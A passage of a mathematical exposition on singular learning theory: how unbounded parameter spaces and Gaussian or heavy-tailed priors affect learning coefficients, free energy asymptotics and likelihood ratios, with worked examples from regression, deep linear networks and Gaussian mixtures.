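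The zeta function result is classical. *Archimedean Zeta Functions and Oscillatory Integrals* (León-Cardenal, 2021) states it for any non-constant polynomial and any Schwartz function, meaning a smooth function that decays faster than every negative power of ‖w‖, as do all its derivatives. Israel Gelfand posed the problem for compactly supported functions at the 1954 International Congress of Mathematicians. Joseph Bernstein and Sergei Gelfand solved it with Hironaka's theorem in 1969, and Atiyah did so independently. León-Cardenal's proof treats functions of compact support and extends to Schwartz functions by density. The extension needs bounds that do not worsen as the support grows, which Atiyah's compactification provides.

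A prior with power-law tails also works if its density falls fast enough, but the required rate depends on K. With φ proportional to ρ^N, the surfaces at infinity can have poles, and a large enough N moves them to the left of −λ. Since ρ^N is at least (1 + R²)^(−N) inside the ball of radius R, the volume of the region K < t in that ball is at most a constant times (1 + R²)^N t^λ (−log t)^(m−1). This bound grows as a power of R, as the shell argument requires.

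λ can change when the prior's tails decay more slowly than a Gaussian's. Suppose the observations have mean f²·(x − 1, y − 1) and standard Gaussian noise, where f = x² + (xy − 1)², and the true mean is zero. Since f is never zero, W_0 is the single point (1, 1), where the model is regular and the local coefficient is 1. Near the curve xy = 1, K falls like y^(−6) as y grows. With independent standard Cauchy priors, the part of the region K < t far out along this curve has probability of order √t, so λ is 1/2. With a Gaussian prior of variance one, that probability is roughly exp(−c t^(−1/3)) for some c > 0, and λ stays at 1.

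The condition that K has a real zero is also necessary. If K is never zero but gets arbitrarily close to zero, as a² + (ab − 1)² does, every relevant surface lies at infinity. Then the zeta function has no poles and V(t) falls faster than every power of t.

### A second proof by integration by parts

Bernstein found another proof in 1972 that avoids resolving K at infinity. He showed that every non-zero polynomial K satisfies an identity

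b(z) K^z = P(z) K^(z+1),

where b is a non-zero polynomial in z and P(z) is a differential operator whose coefficients are polynomials in w and z. The choice of b with the lowest degree and leading coefficient 1 is the Bernstein-Sato polynomial.

Multiply both sides by φ and integrate over R^d. Each integration by parts moves a derivative from K^(z+1) to φ, and the Gaussian makes the boundary terms at infinity vanish. The result is

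ζ(z) = (1/b(z)) ∫ K^(z+1) P*(z)φ dw,

where P* is the adjoint of P, the operator that these integrations produce. Initially one needs the real part of z to be large, so that K^(z+1) has enough derivatives. But the integral on the right converges whenever the real part of z exceeds −1, and so it extends ζ to that region. A derivative of a Gaussian is a polynomial times the same Gaussian, so one can repeat the argument and extend ζ by another unit each time. The only possible poles are the roots of b and the numbers that lie a whole number below them.

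*Introduction to the monodromy conjecture* (2024) uses this argument for real polynomials, first with compactly supported functions and then with rapidly decaying ones. *Bernstein-Sato polynomials in commutative algebra* (2021) gives the corresponding list of candidate poles for the complex zeta function, which is defined by an integral over complex space.

For K = w² the identity is

(d²/dw²) (w²)^(z+1) = 4(z + 1)(z + 1/2) (w²)^z,

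so b has roots −1/2 and −1. With a Gaussian prior, ζ(z) is (2σ²)^z Γ(z + 1/2)/√π, which has poles at −1/2, −3/2 and so on, but none at −1. A root of b is therefore only a candidate.

The largest root of b can be greater than −λ. *Introduction to the monodromy conjecture* notes that b is the least common multiple of the local polynomials, which include those at complex zeros of K. For K = w²(1 + w²)⁴, the zeros at ±i have order four and give b a root at −1/4. The only real zero is w = 0, where K behaves like w², so λ = 1/2.

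Every local learning coefficient on W_0 corresponds to a candidate pole, and only finitely many candidates lie to the right of any given negative number, so the local coefficients have a minimum, λ. If we multiply φ by a smooth cut-off at radius R, then for every R the zeta function of the truncated prior has no pole to the right of −λ, and its order at −λ is at most m. As R grows, the truncated prior and its derivatives converge to φ and its derivatives, even after multiplication by any polynomial. By the formula above, the coefficients of the zeta function at each candidate pole also converge. Coefficients that are zero for every R stay zero in the limit, so the full Gaussian adds no pole to the right of −λ and does not raise the order at −λ.

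### From K to the data

Suppose the regression function is a combination of finitely many fixed features,

y = Φ_1(w) e_1(x) + … + Φ_M(w) e_M(x) + noise,

where the Φ_j are polynomials in w and the noise is Gaussian with variance one. For a network with polynomial activations, the e_j are the monomials in x that can appear in the output. Assume that the features have finite second moments and that no non-zero combination of them vanishes for almost every input. Let α and β be the smallest and largest eigenvalues of the matrix of averages E[e_i(x)e_j(x)]. Then α is positive.

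Let u_0 be the vector of true coefficients and let v = Φ(w) − u_0. Then K lies between α|v|²/2 and β|v|²/2. In *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory*, Aoyagi (2025) proves a bound of this kind for regression functions that are polynomials in the inputs. Lin shows that, on a compact set, bounding K above and below by multiples of the same sum of squares determines both λ and m. Here α and β are the same for every w in R^d, so the comparison does not require compactness.

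Write e for the vector of features and ε_i for the noise terms, and set

G_n = (1/√n) Σ ε_i e(X_i), Σ_n = (1/n) Σ e(X_i) e(X_i)ᵀ.

Expanding the square in the log-likelihood gives

nK_n(w) = (n/2) vᵀΣ_n v − √n ⟨v, G_n⟩.

By the law of large numbers, the eigenvalues of Σ_n lie between α/2 and 2β with probability tending to one. For the last term, use

√n |v||G_n| ≤ (α/8) n|v|² + (2/α)|G_n|².

Together these give, for every w in R^d at once,

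(α/8) n|v|² − R_n ≤ nK_n(w) ≤ 2β n|v|² + R_n, R_n = (2/α)|G_n|².

The random term R_n does not depend on w. It is also bounded in probability, because G_n has mean zero and a fixed covariance matrix. So, up to a factor of at most exp(R_n) either way, the integral of exp(−nK_n) against the prior lies between the integrals of exp(−2βn|v|²) and exp(−(α/8)n|v|²). Both exponents are multiples of the polynomial |v|², which has a real zero because W_0 is not empty. Each integral is therefore of order n^(−λ)(log n)^(m−1), and

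F_n = nS_n + λ log n − (m−1) log log n + O_p(1)

holds with no restriction on w. The number of observations has to be large compared with the number of features, but at no point does the proof need a bound on K_n − K that is uniform over the parameters.

The same inequality gives the right order of magnitude for the generalization error. The posterior average of nK is at most exp(2R_n) times the ratio of ∫ nK exp(−(α/8)n|v|²)φ dw to ∫ exp(−2βn|v|²)φ dw. This ratio stays bounded, so the posterior average of K is of order 1/n in probability. By Jensen's inequality, the generalization error of the predictive density is at most this average. *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory* also compares empirical and population risk in both directions, on a compact parameter space but for losses that need not be log-likelihoods. Its bounds on the posterior average of the risk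 use minus the logarithm of an integral of this type, divided by n, which is of order (log n)/n for fixed λ.

The argument does not give the constant in E[G_n] = λ/n + o(1/n). The upper and lower bounds on nK_n have different coefficients, so the resulting bounds on F_n differ by an amount that does not shrink as n grows. For example, a remainder equal to sin(log n) would satisfy every bound above, but its increment from n to n + 1 is about cos(log n)/n, which is of the same order as λ/n. Nothing suggests that such oscillations occur in polynomial models, but ruling them out requires knowing the limiting shape of the posterior, as does finding the limiting distribution of the O_p(1) term.

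### Checks against exact results

In the simplest exact check the model is linear in its parameters. Rao (2026), in *Evidence Slopes and Effective Dimension in Singular Linear Models*, studies

y = xᵀBθ + noise, with a Gaussian prior θ ~ N(0, τ²I_d) and a known matrix B of rank r < d.

Here d − r directions of θ have no effect on the data, so W_0 is an unbounded flat subspace. The marginal likelihood has a closed form. In the free energy, the part that grows with the complexity of the model is

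½ log det( I_d + (τ²/s²) AᵀA ),

where A is the n × d matrix with rows xᵀB and s² is the noise variance. AᵀA has r eigenvalues that grow like n, and the others are zero. The determinant therefore contributes (r/2) log n plus a bounded term, in agreement with λ = r/2 and m = 1.

The BIC penalty of (d/2) log n is too large by ((d − r)/2) log n. Rao's proposition states this difference in the log marginal likelihood with the opposite sign, but the simulations show the negative slope that the calculation predicts. Rao fixed d = 6 and varied the rank from 1 to 6. The slope of the BIC error against log n was strongly negative at rank 1 and close to zero at rank 6. Replacing d/2 with r/2 kept the slope near zero at every rank. These simulations test the treatment of unbounded flat directions but not of singularities, since a flat subspace has none.

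Deep linear networks are a harder test. In *Bayesian Interpolation with Deep Linear Networks*, Hanin and Zlokapa (2022) use Meijer G-functions to derive exact marginal likelihoods for networks of any depth and widths with one output and Gaussian priors on all the weights. These results cannot directly confirm the free energy formula, because they assume zero noise and no more observations than input dimensions. To test the formula, one can keep their prior, add noise, fix the input dimension and let the number of observations n grow.

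Let the inputs number N_0 and the hidden layers have widths N_1, …, N_L. The network computes θᵀx, where θᵀ is the product of all the weight matrices. Multiplying a fixed row vector by a Gaussian matrix gives a Gaussian vector whose length is proportional to that of the original. Working through the layers from the output, one finds that |θ|² is a constant times a product of independent chi-squared variables with N_0, N_1, …, N_L degrees of freedom. If the truth is zero and the inputs have identity covariance, then K = |θ|²/2 and

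ζ(z) = C^z ∏_ℓ Γ(z + N_ℓ/2) / Γ(N_ℓ/2)

for some constant C. The first pole is at minus half the smallest width, counting N_0 as a width, and its order is the number of layers with that width. So λ is half the smallest width and m is the number of ties.

If the true θ is not zero, the prior density of θ is smooth and positive at the true θ, so the model behaves like ordinary regression, with λ = N_0/2 and m = 1.

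Aoyagi gives λ and m for deep linear networks of any widths, but assumes a prior with compact support. Let r be the rank of the true matrix, and let M_0, M_1, … be the widths of the layers, including the output layer, each minus r. The formula uses a set of layers with the smallest M_i and combines sums and sums of squares of their M_i. For one output, it simplifies to the values above for every choice of widths.

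| Inputs, then hidden widths | Number of weights | λ and m, truth zero | λ, truth not zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2 | 8 | 1 and 1 | 3/2 |
| 2, 2 | 6 | 1 and 2 | 1 |
| 2, 2, 2 | 10 | 1 and 3 | 1 |
| 10, 3 | 33 | 3/2 and 1 | 5 |

With several outputs the zeta function no longer splits in this way, but by the theorem for polynomial K, Aoyagi's values of λ and m still hold under the Gaussian prior. For example, a product of two 2 × 2 matrices with true product zero has λ = 3/2 and m = 1. This λ matches the behavior of K near pairs of rank-one matrices whose product is zero. These pairs form a five-dimensional unbounded subset of the eight-dimensional parameter space, and K grows quadratically in the remaining three directions, each of which contributes 1/2 to λ. Adding biases to each layer increases λ by half the number of outputs.

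### A volume bound that ignores dimension

Resolution gives the exact exponent but no usable constant. A cruder bound on V(t) has an explicit constant that does not depend on the number of parameters. Bounds of this type are usually named after Anthony Carbery and James Wright. Nazarov, Sodin and Volberg give a short proof for convex sets in *The Geometric Kannan-Lovász-Simonovits Lemma* and explain how their method extends to measures with a log-concave density, including the Gaussian.

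Their proof starts on a line. Remez's inequality says that if a polynomial of degree D is at most c in absolute value on a subset E of an interval J, then on all of J it is at most (4|J|/|E|)^D c. To pass to R^d, they cut the space repeatedly with hyperplanes into long thin pieces, on each of which the problem is nearly one-dimensional. For any s ≥ 1 and c > 0, this gives

Prob( |K| ≥ (4s)^D c ) ≤ Prob( |K| ≥ c )^s.

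Let M be the value that K exceeds with prior probability 1/e, and set c = (4s)^(−D) M. The left-hand side is then 1/e, and so the probability that K < c is at most 1 − exp(−1/s), which is at most 1/s. In terms of t = c, this says

V(t) ≤ 4 (t/M)^(1/D).

For t above 4^(−D)M the bound is trivial, so it holds for every t. It follows that λ ≥ 1/D, and that for every n and every a > 0,

∫ exp(−anK) φ dw ≤ 4 Γ(1 + 1/D) (anM)^(−1/D).

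Combined with the two-sided bound on K_n, the result of Nazarov and colleagues therefore gives a lower bound on the free energy at finite n. The exponent is the best possible for K = w^D with D even, but the bound can be very weak for networks. If K is the square of a product of L weights, then D = 2L and the bound gives λ ≥ 1/(2L), whereas the true value is 1/2 at every depth.

### Networks with monomial activations

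For networks with activation x^r, algebraic geometers have recently found λ for many true functions that need every neuron. Graziani computed it in *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities*. Consider a fully connected network without biases, and let

d′ = number of weights − number of hidden neurons.

The number d′ is the dimension that remains after removing the rescaling symmetries. The derivative of the map from weights to functions has rank at most d′ at a parameter with no inactive or redundant neurons. Graziani calls such a parameter good if the rank is exactly d′.

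The theorem assumes a compact parameter set whose interior contains a parameter that computes the true function. The true function must not be computable with an inactive or redundant neuron, nor be a limit of functions that are. If every real parameter in the set that computes the truth is good, then

λ = d′/2 and m = 1.

Near a good parameter, one can choose coordinates so that the function depends on exactly d′ of them and its derivative with respect to those d′ has full rank. K then lies between two constant multiples of the sum of their squares, as in a regular model with d′ parameters. If instead the derivative has rank k < d′ at some interior parameter that gives the true function, then λ ≤ (d′ + k)/4 < d′/2.

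In Graziani's earlier example of a function that comes from three separate orbits, the network has 12 weights and 4 hidden neurons, so d′ = 8 and λ = 4 with m = 1. The true function is a singular point of the set of functions the network can compute, but the learning coefficient is the same as for a typical function because each orbit on its own looks regular.

Checking every parameter that computes a function is usually hard. Kohn and colleagues make it unnecessary when the activation has a large enough degree. For networks with L layers of weights and largest width N, they prove that if

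r > 9 (N(N − 1))^(L−1),

the derivative loses rank exactly at parameters with an inactive or redundant neuron. Their proof uses a version of Mason's theorem, the analogue for polynomials of the abc conjecture in number theory. For width two and three layers of weights the condition is r > 36, far above the degrees anyone uses in practice. With a single hidden layer much smaller degrees are enough. Graziani's note shows that r ≥ 3 works if the hidden layer is no wider than the input and no narrower than the output, and r = 2 works if the hidden layer and output also have the same width.

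If a network with fewer neurons can represent the truth, λ can be much smaller. Kohn and colleagues calculate that a spare neuron between layers of widths p and q adds at least min(p, q) − 1 dimensions to W_0. Near a smooth point of W_0, K is at most a constant times the squared distance to W_0. So for large r, λ is at most (d′ − min(p, q) + 1)/2.

When the truth is the zero function, the origin is a worst parameter, meaning that no point of W_0 has a smaller local coefficient. Multiplying all weights by a positive number multiplies K by a power of that number, which does not affect local coefficients. Scaling can therefore bring any point of W_0 arbitrarily close to the origin without changing its coefficient.

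On a compact set, λ can depend on where the boundary cuts W_0. A single neuron with one input computes b a^r x^r. For r = 2 and true function zero, K is proportional to b²a⁴. The uniform prior gives three different answers on three regions:

- on the square |a| ≤ 1, |b| ≤ 1, λ = 1/4
- on the wedge |b| ≤ a ≤ 1, λ = 1/3
- on the rectangle 1 ≤ a ≤ 2, |b| ≤ 1, λ = 1/2

The most singular parameters have a = 0. The square contains a segment of them, the wedge meets them only at its tip, and the rectangle contains none. With a Gaussian prior on R², the zeta function is proportional to cᶻ Γ(z + 1/2)Γ(2z + 1/2) for a constant c > 0. Its largest pole is at z = −1/4, so λ = 1/4.

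Graziani's theorem must allow for such effects because every compact set cuts through the unbounded rescaling orbits. With a positive prior on R^d, there is no boundary, so every real parameter that computes the truth is an interior point. Rescaling also preserves the rank of the derivative, so it is enough to check one parameter on each orbit. The answer is d′/2 if all of these parameters are good, and less than d′/2 otherwise.

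Removing the boundary allows parameters to go to infinity while the functions they compute approach the truth. Graziani's note excludes such parameters by taking a compact parameter set. With a Gaussian prior they remain in the integral, but for polynomial networks they correspond to surfaces entirely at infinity, which add no poles.

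## When behaviour at infinity changes the answer

A Gaussian prior falls off faster than any power of the parameters, fast enough to make distant parameters harmless when K is a polynomial. Other analytic losses can approach zero at infinity as fast as the Gaussian does. *Evidence bounds in singular models* (Bhattacharya, Pati and colleagues) explains the compactness assumption as a way to avoid extra technical conditions, including some on the tails of the log-likelihood ratio. These tails can change the leading term of the free energy. Without compactness, λ can depend on the variance of the prior, and the free energy can exceed nS_n by a power of n.

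### A bump that moves away from the data

Take the regression function

f(x) = b exp( −(x − a)² / (2s²) ),

a bump of height b, centre a and fixed width s. Let the inputs be normal with mean zero and variance τ², let the noise have variance one, and let the true function be zero. Averaging f² over the inputs gives

K(a, b) = ( s / (2√q) ) b² exp(−a²/q), q = s² + 2τ².

The minimum set is the line b = 0. K is a positive multiple of b² near every point of this line, so the local learning coefficient is 1/2 with multiplicity 1 everywhere on it. But as |a| grows, the bump moves to where inputs are rare, and its height affects K less.

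Give a and b independent normal priors with variances σ_a² and σ_b². K < t means that |b| is below a constant times √t exp(a²/(2q)). If σ_a² < q, this bound has a finite average over a, and V(t) is of order √t. If σ_a² > q, the average is infinite. Most of V(t) then comes from values of |a| near or above √(q log(1/t)), where b can have its ordinary size and K is still below t. The prior probability of such a is about t^(q/(2σ_a²)), so

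λ = min( 1/2, (s² + 2τ²)/(2σ_a²) ).

For s = τ = 1 and σ_a = 3 this is 1/6. For σ_a² = 3√2 it is 1/(2√2), which is irrational, and the standard theory rules out irrational values. The standard theorem gives λ = 1/2 on every ball that meets the line, so the true value cannot be found from local coefficients.

The zeta function also has a different form. Its integrals over a and b separate, and

ζ(z) = C^z · ( Γ(z + 1/2)/√π ) · ( 1 + 2σ_a² z/q )^(−1/2), C = sσ_b²/√q.

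When σ_a² > q, the singularity furthest to the right is at −q/(2σ_a²), and it is an inverse square root instead of a pole. V(t) therefore behaves like t^λ (−log t)^(−1/2), as if the multiplicity were 1/2, and

F_n = nS_n + λ log n + ½ log log n + O_p(1).

At σ_a² = q exactly, λ is 1/2 and the multiplicity is in effect 3/2.

Replacing K by K_n changes this by only a bounded amount. Parameters with |a| above √(q log n) contribute, on average over samples, no more than their prior probability, which is of the right order. For smaller |a|, integrating over b leaves a factor of about exp(Z_a²/2), where Z_a is a standard normal variable for each a. The weight of a rises so steeply as |a| approaches √(q log n) that only an interval of width about 1/√(log n) near that value matters, and Z_a hardly changes across it.

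At n = 10,000, with s = τ = σ_b = 1 and K in place of K_n, the negative log of the integral is 4.1 for σ_a = 1 and 1.9 for σ_a = 3. In the second case, about 70% of the posterior mass has |a| > 4.5, compared with 13% of the prior mass. The largest of 10,000 standard normal inputs is usually below 4, so the typical bump is centred beyond all the data and only its tail overlaps them. As n grows, the posterior moves further out and does not settle near any point of W_0.

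Even a moderately wide prior can change λ. For narrow bumps, λ changes as soon as the prior on the centre is more than √2 times as wide as the distribution of the inputs. Bounding the inputs does not prevent the change. If x is uniform between −1 and 1, K falls like b² exp(−(|a| − 1)²/s²), up to powers of |a|, and λ changes at σ_a = s. For wider priors, λ is s²/(2σ_a²), and the free energy has an additional term (s/σ_a²)√(log n), which grows more slowly than the log n term of the usual formula but faster than the log log n term.

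### Losses that fall like a power

With a Gaussian prior, a loss that falls only like a power of the parameters does no such damage, but a heavy-tailed prior can restore the problem. Let each observation be a single number with Gaussian noise of variance one, true mean 0 and model mean b/(1 + a²)^(k/2), where k > 0. Then

K(a, b) = b² / ( 2(1 + a²)^k ).

The minimum set is again the line b = 0, and the local coefficient is 1/2 at every point on it. As in the earlier case with vector observations, one random variable bounds the fluctuations at all parameters, so the free energy follows V(t).

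Let b have a normal prior, and let the prior density of a fall like |a|^(−1−α). Student's t distribution with α degrees of freedom has such tails, and α = 1 is the Cauchy distribution. K < t means that |b| is below about √(2t)|a|^k for large |a|. If α > k, the average of |a|^k is finite and V(t) is of order √t. If α < k, most of V(t) comes from |a| above t^(−1/(2k)), an event of probability about t^(α/(2k)). Hence

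λ = min( 1/2, α/(2k) ),

with m = 1 except at α = k, where λ = 1/2 and m = 2. A Gaussian prior on a has finite moments of every order, so λ stays at 1/2 for every k.

With k = 3 and a Cauchy prior, λ is 1/6, the same as for the wide Gaussian prior on the bump. At n = 10,000, the negative log of the integral is 1.6 under the Cauchy prior and 3.4 under a standard normal prior. For any fixed number of degrees of freedom α, some models of this type have k > α, so behaviour at infinity still changes λ. The scalar product model does not have this problem because its low-loss region narrows as |a| grows, whereas the region here widens.

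### Distance and volume on unbounded domains

An inequality due to Stanisław Łojasiewicz helps to separate the two kinds of loss. On a compact set, an analytic K satisfies

K(w) ≥ C · dist(w, W_0)^p

for some positive C and p, provided W_0 is not empty. A parameter with small loss is then close to a perfect one. On unbounded sets this can fail, as *Global Łojasiewicz inequalities on comparing the rate of growth of polynomial functions* (2019) points out. That paper proves a global version, comparing the growth of two polynomials, for almost all pairs. Networks with rescaling symmetries give very special polynomials, however, so a result about almost all of them is of limited use here.

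A weaker inequality covers every polynomial. For F of degree d in M variables, with zero set Z, *Some estimations of the Łojasiewicz exponent* (2021) quotes the bound

|F(x)| ≥ C · ( dist(x, Z) / (1 + |x|²) )^( d(6d−3)^(M−1) ).

For (ab − 1)², with d = 4 and M = 2, the exponent is 84, even though this loss is quadratic in the distance near each point of the hyperbola. For a Gaussian prior, the important part is the denominator, which weakens the inequality only by a power of |x| far from the origin. The power-law loss b²/(2(1 + a²)^k) also satisfies an inequality of this kind. The bump does not satisfy one for any exponent, because points with b = 1 are always at distance 1 from W_0, while K at those points falls like exp(−a²/q), faster than every power of 1/(1 + a²).

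Stronger conditions remove the denominator, but they exclude the cases of interest. *Łojasiewicz inequalities with explicit exponent for smallest singular value functions* (2016) shows that if a smallest singular value function has a zero and its slope stays above a positive constant outside some ball, then its zero set is compact. Far from the origin, the function is then at least a positive constant times the distance to that set. The condition therefore fails whenever the minimum set contains an unbounded orbit.

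Bounds on volume bear more directly on λ. Nguyen, Dau and colleagues (2018), in *Volume estimates of sublevel sets of real polynomials*, combine a global Łojasiewicz inequality with a bound on the volume of tubes around algebraic sets. Inside a cube of side 2r in R^d, they show that the set where |P| ≤ δ has volume at most

C ( δ^(1/D) r^(d−1) + δ^(d/D) ),

where D is the degree of a suitable monomial in P and C does not depend on r or δ. The volume grows no faster than r^(d−1), so a Gaussian weight makes the sum over shells converge. For the bump, the area with |a| < r and K < t instead grows like √t exp(r²/(2q)), up to powers of r. The prior density of a falls like exp(−r²/(2σ_a²)). These two exponentials balance at σ_a² = q, which is where λ begins to change.

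For some polynomials, the bound on area does not depend on the radius r. Nguyen and colleagues give the example (y − x³)² + (x − y³)², whose zeros are isolated points. For small δ, the area where this polynomial is below δ is at most Cδ^ν, with C and ν independent of r.

The low-loss region can have finite area even when the minimum set is unbounded. Let the observations be pairs with mean (x²y, xy²) and standard Gaussian noise, and let the true mean be (0, 0). Then 2K = x²y²(x² + y²), and W_0 consists of both coordinate axes. Far along the x-axis, K < t requires |y| to be less than about √(2t)/x², which has a finite integral. K is homogeneous of degree 6, so multiplying both parameters by t^(1/6) turns the region K < 1 into the region K < t and multiplies its area by exactly t^(1/3). A flat prior on the whole plane gives a proper posterior here, with λ = 1/3 and m = 1.

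Ta and Pham (2021), in *Bounds for volumes of sub-level sets of polynomials and applications*, use the same polynomial on the unit square. Their general bounds, which use only degrees and dimensions, place the exponent between 1/6 and 1/2. They get 1/3 by citing the scaling result for homogeneous polynomials. The constant in their upper bound depends on the bounded set, so by itself the bound does not give a uniform estimate over a sequence of growing balls.

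### Thresholds at infinity

Algebraic geometers have a counterpart of λ at infinity. The log canonical threshold of a polynomial map P at a point is the largest c such that |P|^(−2c′) has a finite integral near the point for every c′ < c. With K in place of |P|², real variables and a positive prior density, this is the local learning coefficient. Bivià-Ausina and Rashkovskii (2026), in *Log canonical thresholds at infinity*, define the threshold at infinity as the infimum of the values of c for which |P|^(−2c) has a finite integral outside some compact set. This threshold bounds c from below, while the local one bounds it from above, because increasing c makes the integrand larger near a zero of P but smaller where |P| is large.

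In one complex variable the threshold at infinity is 1/deg P. For maps of d variables with |P| tending to infinity, it lies between d/deg P and d/L. Here L is the Łojasiewicz exponent at infinity, the largest power for which |P(z)| ≥ C|z|^L at all large z. When |P| stays small along some path to infinity, the lower bound still holds but the upper one is lost, and small changes in the polynomial can then matter. Bivià-Ausina and Rashkovskii consider

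P_k(x, y) = x^k y(y² − 1),

and find that the region |P_k| ≤ 1 has finite volume only for k = 2.

The condition on k is the same in real variables, where the reason is easy to see. At fixed y, the values of x form an interval of length 2|y(y² − 1)|^(−1/k). The integral of this length over y diverges near y = 0 and y = ±1 if k = 1, and for large |y| if k is 3 or more.

They work over the complex numbers and use ordinary volume, with no prior. They note that a weight (1 + |z|²)^(−κ) with κ > d makes the total volume finite. If one also replaces |P| by max(|P|, 1), so that zeros play no role, the threshold is always zero. Any proper prior has the same effect. The threshold at infinity therefore helps decide whether a flat prior gives finite integrals, but it does not determine λ for a Gaussian prior.

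### A truth that the model only approaches

One of their examples is the map (z_1, z_1z_2 − 1), which has no zeros. The set where both |z_1| and |z_1z_2 − 1| are below 1 has infinite volume, so the threshold defined with max(|P|, 2) is infinite. The real version of this map is the model from earlier in which the observations have mean (a, ab), standard Gaussian noise and true mean (0, 1). Its loss is

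K(a, b) = ( a² + (ab − 1)² ) / 2.

For fixed b, the best choice of a gives K = 1/(2(1 + b²)), so K approaches zero only as |b| grows.

With a flat prior, the region K < t has infinite area for every t > 0, as in the complex case, and the posterior is improper for the same reason as in the scalar product model.

A Gaussian prior with variance σ² on both parameters leads to the opposite extreme. K < t requires b² to be above 1/(2t) − 1, which has prior probability of roughly exp(−1/(4σ²t)), so no finite λ exists. The growth of the free energy comes from a trade-off between the loss and the prior. A parameter with a ≈ 1/b costs about

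n/(2b²) + b²/(2σ²),

which is smallest at b² = σ√n, where it equals √n/σ. Integrating over the neighbourhood of this parameter adds only ¾ log n plus a constant.

The random part is no longer bounded. At the best parameter, a is about n^(−1/4)/√σ, and noise in the first coordinate changes the log-likelihood by an amount of order √n · a. So

F_n = nS_n + √n/σ + O_p(n^(1/4)).

The generalization error is about 1/(2σ√n). For σ = 1 and n = 10,000 this is 0.005, fifty times the 0.0001 expected for a regular model with two parameters.

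Heavier tails on b help considerably. Keep the normal prior on a, and let the density of b fall like |b|^(−1−α). K < t still requires |b| to be at least about t^(−1/2), and for each such b the suitable values of a fill an interval of length about √t/|b|. Integrating √t |b|^(−2−α) over this range gives

V(t) of order t^(1+α/2), and F_n = nS_n + (1 + α/2) log n + O_p(1).

For α below 2, λ is less than 2 even though the model has no true parameter at all.

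The excess of the free energy over nS_n grows fastest when b is bounded. If |b| ≤ R, then K is at least 1/(2(1 + R²)), and the excess is about n/(2(1 + R²)). But the asymptotic order can mislead at moderate sample sizes, as the values in the table show. All of them are computed with K in place of K_n and a standard normal prior on a.

| Prior on b | n = 10,000 | n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard normal | 106.4 | 1,010 |
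| Standard Cauchy | 14.3 | 21.2 |
| Uniform on [−10, 10] | 61.0 | 4,970 |
| Uniform on [−100, 100] | 10.5 | 66 |

At 10,000 observations, the best b under the normal prior is near 10, which is ten standard deviations from zero. The uniform prior on [−10, 10] allows the same b with almost no penalty, so it does better until n is larger. The uniform prior on [−100, 100] does better than even the Cauchy prior at 10,000 observations, but not at a million.

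The Łojasiewicz exponent at infinity predicts the growth under a Gaussian prior. For the map (a, ab − 1) this exponent is −1, since its norm falls like 1/|b| along the best path. Suppose more generally that the observations are vectors whose mean is a polynomial in the parameters, that K has no zero, and that the exponent is −ℓ with ℓ > 0. At distance R from the origin the smallest loss is then of order R^(−2ℓ). Balancing nR^(−2ℓ) against R²/(2σ²) gives an excess free energy of order

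n^(1/(ℓ+1)).

The same balance applies to the earlier paths along which networks approach functions they cannot compute. When a tanh(bx) approaches x, K falls like R^(−4), so the excess is at most of order n^(1/3). When the two cubes approach 3x²y, K falls like R^(−16), so the excess is at most of order n^(1/9), which would be hard to distinguish from a logarithm in any experiment.

### Maximum likelihood in mixtures

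So far the trouble has come from volume. Unbounded parameters can also upset the maximum of the likelihood while leaving the Bayesian integral intact. The classical example, due to John Hartigan in 1985, is the mixture

(1 − p) N(0, 1) + p N(μ, 1),

with p between 0 and 1, any real μ, and data from N(0, 1). Let Λ_n be twice the difference between the maximum log-likelihood and the log-likelihood of the truth. In a regular model Λ_n converges to a chi-squared distribution. Here it tends to infinity.

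*On a surprising behavior of the likelihood ratio test* (Zhang and Volgushev, 2025) describes Hartigan's construction, which restricts μ to J widely separated values and lets p vary freely. The likelihood ratio is then bounded below by a random variable that tends to infinity with J. Each value of μ gives a nearly independent chance to fit the noise, and J can be arbitrarily large when the range of μ is unbounded.

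Hartigan conjectured that Λ_n grows like log log n. Shi and Drton (2024), in *On universal inference in Gaussian mixture models*, trace the proof, which Bickel and Chernoff began in 1993 and Liu and Shao completed in 2004. The exact statement is

Prob( Λ_n − log log n + log(2π²) ≤ x ) → exp( −e^(−x/2) ).

For large μ, up to about √((log n)/2), the standardized gain from adding a component at μ behaves like a stationary Gaussian process with correlation exp(−(μ − μ′)²/2) between μ and μ′. The squared maximum of such a process over an interval of length T grows like 2 log T. The interval of available means has length of order √(log n), so the squared maximum here grows like log log n. The maximizing |μ| becomes uniformly distributed over this growing range.

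This growth is extremely slow. According to the limit law, the threshold that Λ_n exceeds in 5% of samples rises only from 5.2 at 10,000 observations to 6.0 at a billion. *Likelihood Asymptotics in Nonregular Settings* (2022) lists a result showing divergence at the same rate for mixtures of two gamma distributions whose unknown rate parameter is unbounded.

Shi and Drton's result confirms that the wandering component fits only noise. They estimate p and μ on one part of the data and compute the likelihood ratio on the rest. When the two parts are equal in size, twice the log-likelihood ratio is approximately normal with mean −log log n and variance 4 log log n. This statistic tends to minus infinity at the same rate as the ordinary statistic tends to plus infinity.

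The marginal likelihood is less sensitive to large |μ|. At fixed μ and small p, K is about p²(exp(μ²) − 1)/2, so the range of p where K is small shrinks quickly as |μ| increases. With a uniform prior on p and a normal prior on μ, most of V(t) comes from moderate values of μ. Near p = μ = 0, K is about p²μ²/2, which gives λ = 1/2 and m = 2, as on a bounded set.

To check the random part, consider first |μ| above √((log n)/2). With probability close to one, no observation lies much beyond √(2 log n), and on such samples these means contribute at most about n^(−3/4) to the integral. For smaller |μ|, the gain from fitting noise is at most a slowly growing factor, which the shrinking range of p outweighs. So

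F_n = nS_n + ½ log n − log log n + O_p(1),

even though the maximum likelihood diverges.

The noise in the bump model has the same structure, with correlation exp(−τ²(a − a′)²/(2s²q)) between centres a and a′, so its likelihood ratio should diverge at the same rate. But the bump model's low-loss region widens with distance, which also changes λ. We therefore can't tell from the divergence of the likelihood ratio whether the free energy formula holds.

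Kariya and Watanabe (2018), in *Asymptotic Analysis of the Bayesian Likelihood Ratio for Testing Homogeneity*, find that the ratio of marginal likelihoods for this mixture converges to a function of one standard normal variable. However, their prior on μ is uniform between 0 and B_0/√n, an interval that shrinks as the sample grows, so the result does not cover unbounded means.

The distinction matters for model selection criteria that start from the maximum likelihood. In *Learning under Singularity*, Liu and Suzuki (2024) object that the assumptions of sBIC, Drton and Plummer's criterion for singular models, can fail for mixtures with unbounded parameters. In Hartigan's mixture, the maximum log-likelihood exceeds the true distribution's log-likelihood by about ½ log log n. This excess does not change the coefficient of log n, but it is half as large as the multiplicity term. Liu and Suzuki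 instead measure fit by the average log loss of the posterior predictive density on the sample.

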